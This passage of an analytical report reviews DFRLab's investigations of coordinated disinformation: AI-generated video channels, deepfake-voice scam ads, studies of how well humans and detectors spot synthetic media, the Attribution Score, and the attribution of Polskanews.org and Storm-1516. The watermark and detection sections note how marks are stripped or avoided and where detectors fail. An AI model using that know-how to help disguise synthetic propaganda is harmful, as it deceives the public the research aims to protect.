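Separate evidence suggested that the channels were coordinated. Near-identical videos appeared on several channels, and some videos on one channel carried another channel's branding. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. As with the Armenian-language sites, the shared timing is better evidence than the shared files, which could have been stolen.

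DFRLab lists AI-generated content among its indicators of coordination, and this is a mistake. Thousands of unrelated people make videos with the same tools, so their videos look similar. AI use can support a finding of coordination only when the content shares a rare feature, such as the same unusual error.

The 1.8 billion views are the channels' lifetime total, and one channel accounts for more than a billion of them. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and the lab suspects that someone turned older channels into content farms in 2025. Some of the views may therefore come from earlier videos that had nothing to do with AI or the war.

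DFRLab did not name an operator or connect the channels to a state. Advertisements ran on the videos, so money is a possible motive, but the lab could not determine whether the channels received any of the revenue. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* similarly found no clear motive behind AI-driven channels in Southeast Asia, despite several signs of coordination. In *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024), DFRLab thought that profit might also motivate two of the openly pro-Russian accounts, which promoted a marketing agency in Burkina Faso.

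DFRLab's clearest case involving synthetic voices was also commercial. *Spanish-language ads amplify scams using audio deepfakes of public figures* (2024) examined 27 Facebook pages whose ads appeared to show politicians and business leaders endorsing fake investments. The lab listened for errors in the speech. The fake voice of Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, mispronounced the double "l" in "aquellos". The fake voice of Peru's president, Dina Boluarte, said "cien mil" with the lisp of central Spain, and Elon Musk's switched from Spanish to English to say "Tesla Model 3".

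Better voice software would avoid such errors, but the lab also had stronger evidence. It ran reverse image searches on stills from the ads and found the original broadcasts. One ad from January 2024 used an interview with Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, that had aired in February 2022 with different words. Comparing an ad with the original shows that the words were changed, however convincing the voice is. This method fails if the operator generates the picture as well as the voice, because then no original exists.

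The lab did this work by hand because it did not trust the available tools for detecting deepfakes. It found clusters of pages that seemed to share an operator, but it could not identify the people behind them.

### How well people and software recognize AI content

Most of these cases depended on somebody's carelessness. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* finds that careless work is still common in AI-assisted operations, which often have watermarked profile pictures, broken text and stiff synthetic presenters. However, Graphika can only describe operations that have been caught, and careful ones are less likely to be caught.

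In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 adults real portraits and portraits made with generators dating from July 2025. Participants identified 85 percent correctly. Among people using phones, those who paid attention to texture scored about four percentage points higher than otherwise similar participants, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored about two points higher. This supports DFRLab's advice to look for both, although the benefit is small.

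In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), by contrast, 165 people averaged 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Pavão chose Midjourney pictures that were difficult to identify. An operator who generates twenty portraits and keeps the best one is also selecting for pictures that are hard to identify, so the lower figure may better reflect the difficulty an investigator faces.

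People do poorly on video too. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent clips, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and the participants were right 62.5 percent of the time. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim tested 87 viewers, who recognized only 43 percent of clips generated from a text prompt and took more than half of the real nature footage for AI. Neither experiment included sound, but sound may not help much. Sarfraz and colleagues cite work by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance with text, images and audio.

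Detection software has the same difficulty with new generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing detectors on images from 26 recent generators, and most scored close to 50 percent. Many classified almost every image as real. One correctly classified 99.8 percent of the real photographs but only 0.2 percent of the generated images, so its "real" verdict is not useful evidence that an image is real. A new detector the researchers trained on images from the same 26 generators scored 88.5 percent, but an investigator seldom knows which generator an operator used.

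Those images came straight from the generators or from collections of their output. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had actually circulated online, many with false claims about public events, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. General-purpose AI models did better than specialized detectors:

| | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged as AI |
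|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% |
| Specialist language models (average of 6) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% |
| Best overall (Gemini-3.8-Flash) | 60% | 2% |

The general-purpose models used context as well as pixels, as human fact-checkers do. One of them, Kimi-K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 images to remove the surrounding post, Gemini's detection rate on them fell from 78 to 60 percent, so captions and other text had been helping it.

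Results are much better for portraits, the kind of image that matters most for fake accounts. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on the portraits from the human experiment. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8 percent, while people in their twenties scored 88.5 percent. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught every generated portrait but also labeled 22.7 percent of the real photographs as AI-generated.

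Such errors add up when an investigator checks a whole network. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts have generated portraits. At the rates in this experiment, claude-fable-5 would catch all 50 but also flag about 216 real people, while gpt-5.6-sol would catch about 44 and flag about 14 real people. Even with gpt-5.6-sol, roughly one in four flagged accounts would belong to a real person.

Detection software is improving, so poor results on new generators may not last. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a detector that scores 93.4 on 14 generators released after December 2024. This is the same kind of ranking score as in the tests on coordinated accounts, multiplied by 100, so guessing would score 50. Someone still has to choose the cutoff for flagging, which determines how many real people are wrongly flagged.

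### Labels and watermarks

A visible watermark or an "AI-generated" label would make much of this work unnecessary if people left it in place. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* reports that testers could easily remove the watermark that Sora adds to its videos. Euronews (2026) found no watermark on most of a set of fake videos about US immigration agents. The detection company TruthScan noticed that every clip was exactly 10 or 15 seconds long, the two lengths that Sora 2 offered, but trimming a second from a clip would easily remove this clue.

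Invisible watermarks are harder to remove than visible ones. Google embeds one, called SynthID, in videos made with Veo 3. NewsGuard removed the visible marks from images made with another Google generator, and Google's Gemini still identified them as AI-generated in all five tests, probably because an invisible mark remained. Invisible watermarks help investigators only when companies add them. Sixteen of the 26 generators that Ding and colleagues tested are open-source, and someone who runs one on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out. A watermark is therefore good evidence that an image is AI-generated, but investigators can conclude almost nothing from its absence.

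Platforms label AI-generated videos inconsistently, and the labels don't always convince viewers. In DFRLab's West Africa case, one TikTok account posted the same video three times. Two copies had an AI label, but the third, which had been cropped or resized, did not. In April 2026, PolitiFact found that people commenting on fake videos of American soldiers seemed to believe them even when they were labeled as AI-generated.

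AI labels were also missing from most of the protest videos DFRLab describes in *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026). The lab used other evidence to argue that at least 25 accounts were working together. Most had the same or nearly the same profile picture, a Moldovan coat of arms with the words "Moldovan sovereigntists", and some accounts made the videos while others spread them. Some of the most effective accounts belonged to well-known local influencers with large audiences.

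## How DFRLab attributes a campaign to a state

Public evidence can often show that accounts or websites have the same operator, but it seldom shows who that operator is. In his handbook chapter, Nimmo writes that registration records, IP addresses and phone numbers can support a firm attribution, but that often only the platforms can see them. He calls attribution a question of "self-restraint" and advises investigators not to accuse anyone unless they are confident they could prove it. For example, one network of supposedly independent websites mostly copied articles from Iranian government sources. That was enough to attribute the network to pro-Iranian actors, but not to the Iranian government.

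Domain registration records need careful interpretation. Nimmo mentions a site for a so-called "Youth Analysis Group" whose record named the finance department of a Russian military district. In August 2020, by contrast, Yahoo News linked antifa.com to Russia because someone had registered the domain there from 2013 to 2019. Mashable and the research blog NixIntel objected that this did not establish a link to Russian actors. DFRLab's *Evaluating contradictory foreign interference allegations in the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) found that the original claim still spread far more widely, with a social media impact score of 222,134 against 357 for the rebuttals.

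### The Attribution Score

DFRLab built the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker to help people judge allegations that foreign actors used digital means to interfere in a US presidential election. The tracker is a public database of these allegations, with editions for 2020 and 2024. It rates each one with the Attribution Score, which gives a point for each of 18 statements that is true. Five statements concern the credibility of whoever makes the allegation, three the allegation's objectivity, five its evidence and five its transparency.

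In 2020, DFRLab considered an allegation with 15 or more points "especially reliable" and one with six or fewer in need of careful scrutiny, according to *Making sense of foreign interference claims*. DFRLab's announcement of the 2024 edition repeats the statements but not these thresholds. The 2020 methodology page, *Case Selection*, explains that the score measures how reliable an attribution looks from public sources and is not a fact-check. A true claim can therefore score badly if an intelligence agency keeps its evidence secret, and an honest mistake by a respected institute can score well if the institute shows how it reached its conclusion.

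The 2020 tracker started with 65 cases involving 17 countries and listed 80 by late October. The 2024 edition started with more than 40 and listed over 75 by the following January, according to DFRLab's *a look back at 2024* (2025). In both years the lab found that US technology companies backed their claims with better public evidence than US officials did. In one 2020 case, the State Department's Global Engagement Center said bots were spreading Chinese government messages about COVID-19. Twitter could not confirm this from a sample of 5,000 accounts, and said many of them belonged to government bodies, nonprofits and journalists.

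This finding matters to the public because weakly supported claims can spread widely. Two of the 2020 allegations with the most media impact were also among the least transparent. In one, unnamed officials said that "foreign adversaries" had infiltrated the George Floyd protests. The finding doesn't show that companies are right more often, since officials may have good evidence that they cannot publish.

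The score weights all statements equally, so an accurate headline counts as much as independent corroboration. Eight of the 18 points depend on who makes the claim and how they word it. If a well-regarded, openly funded institute announced in sober language that Russia runs a certain network but offered no evidence, the claim would get those eight points and a ninth for naming a state, which is well above the range that calls for scrutiny.

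There is a case for giving a point for naming a culprit, because nobody can check a claim about unspecified "foreign adversaries". But the point also rewards investigators who go further than the evidence allows, which is the mistake Nimmo warns about.

Two other statements are hard to satisfy together. A claim earns one point if it uses information that only the claimant can obtain, such as classified files or a platform's internal data, and another if outsiders can replicate it from open sources. A platform could earn both by acting on login records and publishing enough posts for others to reach the same conclusion. An open-source lab will normally not earn the first point, so DFRLab's own reports can seldom score more than 17.

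The 2024 tracker also uses the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed in 2020 to measure how far an operation spread. In Category One the messages stay within one community on one platform. They reach the mainstream media in Category Four and win a celebrity's endorsement in Category Five. Category Six is for operations that prompt a policy response or other concrete action, or that include a call for violence. An operation can reach Category Six without anyone knowing who ran it. DFRLab had to drop its 2020 measure of an allegation's media impact, partly because CrowdTangle had closed.

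### The case of Polskanews.org

*Polskanews.org*, a March 2026 study that DFRLab carried out with the investigation software maker Erebus, shows how far open sources can go toward identifying the state behind a campaign. It examines a website that had presented itself since August 2020 as an independent Polish outlet. The site's early articles accused Poland of orchestrating the protests against Belarus's president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka. At least one contributor, "Marek Kołodziejczyk", was invented, and his portrait was a mirrored photo belonging to a real user of the Russian social network VKontakte.

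The researchers searched 3,278 archived copies of the site's pages for traces of Russian. They found the best evidence in the code of four articles from October and November 2020. Word processors label text with its language, and these labels can survive when someone pastes an article into a website. A Polish writer's document would normally have Polish as its default language, but these articles had Russian as the default and marked the Polish text as an exception.

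The researchers also found Cyrillic letters inside Polish words. One article uses the Polish letter "ó" correctly 21 times, but three times has the Cyrillic "у" instead, which stands for the same sound in Russian. DFRLab attributes this to a native Russian speaker typing the familiar letter out of habit. This is plausible but less certain than the lab suggests, because "у" is on the E key of a standard Russian keyboard, so the typist would have had to switch layouts in the middle of a word. It is easier to explain why one headline begins with a Cyrillic "С" instead of a Latin "C". Both letters are on the same key, so the typist probably forgot to switch layouts.

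The researchers counted 125 instances of Cyrillic, but some repeat the same mistake. WordPress copies a headline into web addresses and links, so the single "С" turned up on 23 archived pages. The researchers set aside Cyrillic that had an innocent explanation, such as embedded posts from Ukrainian accounts and the names of Russian-language sources.

The combined language evidence makes it very likely that someone who worked in Russian prepared some of the articles. It is weak evidence of where that person lived or who employed them, because millions of people outside Russia and Belarus speak Russian, including many in Poland.

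The site's working hours help locate its operators. Until automatic posting began in 2023, most activity fell between 06:00 and 16:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. in Minsk and Moscow. DFRLab argues that a real Polish outlet would publish around the clock, but a small one might not. A better argument is that activity started at 06:00 UTC in both summer and winter. Poland changes its clocks and Belarus and Russia do not, so an office in Warsaw would have had to start an hour earlier, local time, in winter. The hours cannot show whether the operators were in Minsk or Moscow, or whether they worked for a government office or a private company.

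The evidence for Belarus in particular comes from the site's politics and audience. Two days before Poland's October 2023 election, the site reported that the governing party was collecting the names of opposition marchers. DFRLab found no other Polish outlet that carried the story, but two Belarusian Telegram channels repeated it in Russian, though their operators may simply have liked it. The site also stopped publishing original articles in its military and opinion sections four days after the election, which would fit either an operation aimed at the vote or a site that had run out of money.

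DFRLab also gives weight to the timing of the site's launch, four days after the Belarusian protests began. However, the study also cites an uploaded screenshot with a file name dated May 23, 2020, so somebody may have been preparing the site more than two months before the protests. They could still have had the Belarusian election in mind, but the site was probably not a quick response to the unrest.

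According to the study, weak clues gain strength when they converge with strong ones, but this is true only if the clues favor one explanation over its rivals. Suppose an investigator initially thinks the Belarusian state and a private sympathizer are equally likely to have run the site. Traces of Russian are about as likely in either case, so the odds stay even no matter how many turn up. If regular office hours are three times as likely in a state operation, finding them makes the odds three to one in favor of the state. That figure is invented, but the example shows why traces of Russian, the most abundant evidence in the study, help least in identifying a government.

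DFRLab seems to recognize this. It has high confidence in the signs of a Russian-speaking operator, but says only that the evidence is consistent with "possible Belarusian state involvement" or coordination between Russia and Belarus. It found no payment, instruction or employee connecting the site to either government.

Russian traces can also come from software. In the Armenian articles from the Storm-1516 study, DFRLab found whole Russian words, such as the verb for "stated", in otherwise fluent sentences. Some words joined a Russian stem to a correct Armenian ending. The lab suspects automated translation from Russian. It concludes that the operators are therefore likely to be Russian speakers, but this inference is weaker because a person can run Russian text through a translator without understanding it. One article also contained stray fragments of English and Chinese, which are poor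 evidence that the operators spoke Chinese.

In the Polish case, DFRLab ruled out translation software as the source of the misplaced "у" because such software doesn't mix alphabets. But four months later, in the Armenian case, it attributed words that mix alphabets to automated translation. Both conclusions may be right, since the Polish articles date from 2020 and the tools have changed since then.

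### Scoring the study

The table applies the 18 statements, in shortened form, to the Polskanews.org study. The scoring is this report's own illustration, not DFRLab's.

| Statement | Point? |
|---|---|
| **Credibility** | |
| No direct financial interest in the outcome | Yes |
| Diverse and transparent funding | Arguable: depends on how much detail the scorer expects |
| No strong endorsement of an ideology | Yes |
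| No link to a political campaign | Yes |
| No history of promoting false information | Yes |
| **Objectivity** | |
| No biased or emotive wording | No: refers to "acts of information warfare" |
| Accurate headline | No: drops the "likely" used in the text |
| Facts kept apart from analysis | Yes |
| **Evidence** | |
| Shows methods, tactics and platforms | Yes |
| Puts engagement and impact in context | No: no readership figures |
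| Identifies the actors and states responsible | Arguable: names Belarus only as a possibility |
| Explains the operation's goal | Yes |
| Uses information only the claimant can get | No |
| **Transparency** | |
| Provides a dataset or archived links | Yes |
| Explains its method | Yes |
| Can be replicated from open sources | Yes |
| Acknowledges limitations | Yes |
| Has independent corroboration | No: Erebus was a partner in the study |

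The total is 11 to 13, in the middle range for which the 2020 tracker gave no guidance. Four or five of those points reflect DFRLab's own standing, not the website. Flatly accusing the Belarusian government on the same evidence would have guaranteed the point for naming a culprit.

### NATO's framework and borrowed attributions

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a framework from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, sorts evidence into three types instead of combining it into one number. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as IP addresses, behavioral evidence covers how the operators work, and contextual evidence covers what they say and who benefits. The framework also distinguishes between evidence from open sources, a company's private data and classified intelligence. A separate legal and ethical assessment covers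 whether naming someone is proportionate.

The Polskanews.org study has technical, behavioral and contextual evidence, but all of it comes from open sources. Sorting the evidence by type shows that the case for a Russian speaker is largely technical and the case for Belarus largely contextual. The Attribution Score does not show that difference. It is more useful for comparing dozens of claims, which was the tracker's purpose.

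The updated framework also grades how involved a state is. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) adapts a ten-step scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. An operation is "state-encouraged" if outsiders run it and the government approves as a matter of policy. Officials might show that approval by repeating the operation's stories. The operation is "state-coordinated" if the government also organizes and supports the outsiders, and "state-ordered" if it commands them. Proving coordination or command usually requires contracts, payments or messages that are not public. On the public evidence, Polskanews.org would be rated "state-encouraged" at most.

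Researchers therefore often rely on someone with better access for the final step of attribution. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations, half of which came from the Atlantic Council (including DFRLab), Graphika and Stanford's Internet Observatory combined. Only 19 contained an original attribution, while 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to someone else's, and four had none. Researchers who relied on others' attributions tried to corroborate them but did not always succeed.

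### Who is behind Storm-1516

DFRLab's work on Storm-1516 follows this pattern. The website analysis in its July 2026 study of Armenia did not identify an operator, and the study cites three main attributions. Microsoft considers the operation a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg "troll factory". The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidizing deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election. *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* describes the center as an affiliate of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

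The third source is the French agency VIGINUM, which analyzed 77 of the operation's campaigns up to March 2025. Its summary names John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, who also runs the CopyCop websites. VIGINUM also investigated Yury Khoroshenky, a "potential officer" of GRU Unit 29155 whom others had publicly accused of financing and coordinating Storm-1516. It corroborated links but could not confirm his direct involvement.

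These three attributions are not fully independent. VIGINUM, for example, used the Treasury's sanctions as a reason to think the Center for Geopolitical Expertise might be responsible for Storm-1516's content. The attributions also differ on which organization is at the center of the operation, but they may be compatible, since a troll factory's former staff could well work for a think tank that the GRU supports.

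Germany later went further, saying it was certain that Russia had used Storm-1516 to try to influence its general election, DW reported. According to Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat*, the foreign ministry cited credible information that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and a second group, the Two-Headed Eagle Movement, were behind the campaign with GRU support. By September 2026, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described the operation as "publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence", careful wording that reports an attribution made by others.

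In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed his work. Hacked files can be incomplete or altered, but the German newsroom Correctiv and the Russian outlet The Insider both examined these. Website analysis cannot supply evidence of payments. The payments support the Treasury's account and, if the center is a GRU affiliate, make "state-coordinated" a reasonable description, but they do not by themselves show that the GRU ordered particular stories.

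The Kremlin may be involved as well. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, a post on the research blog gnidaproject, describes leaked messages in which Sofiya Zakharova of Russia's Presidential Administration shared a report on "successes in Armenia". The report was about a story claiming that Pashinyan owned a mansion in Marseille. Researchers had already attributed that story to Storm-1516. According to the blog, Zakharova's contact was probably connected to the GRU. Sharing the report does not necessarily mean that she commissioned the campaign, but she evidently knew about it and regarded it as a success.

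In another DFRLab case, reporters eventually tied the STOIC network to an Israeli ministry. The lab's suspicion about the Ian56 account turned out to be wrong. The lab began investigating Secondary Infektion after Facebook told it about 21 suspicious accounts. The researchers considered the operation clearly Russian, but *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* acknowledges that several teams had failed to confirm which group was responsible.

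### Funding and independence

DFRLab relies on governments and companies for attributions, which is a problem because it has also received funding from both, including the 2018 donation from Facebook. Pamment and Smith argue that researchers with inside access, many of whom get some funding from industry or government, become dependent on their sponsors and are unlikely to contradict them.

DFRLab's record does not fit the strongest version of this criticism. The lab said in 2018 that it could not verify one of Facebook's removals, and its tracker showed that US officials often made claims without public evidence. The lab also publicized the STOIC network, although Israel is a close US ally.

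Funding could more easily affect which operations get investigated than what a single report finds. Actors in Russia accounted for 49 percent of the attributions in Pamment and Smith's sample, and actors in Iran, the next most common, for 12 percent. Pamment and Smith warn against reading these shares as a measure of the threat, because investigators know Russian methods well and give Russia priority. A donor could benefit from the choice of targets without interfering with any report, and the Attribution Score could not detect this because it rates claims one at a time.
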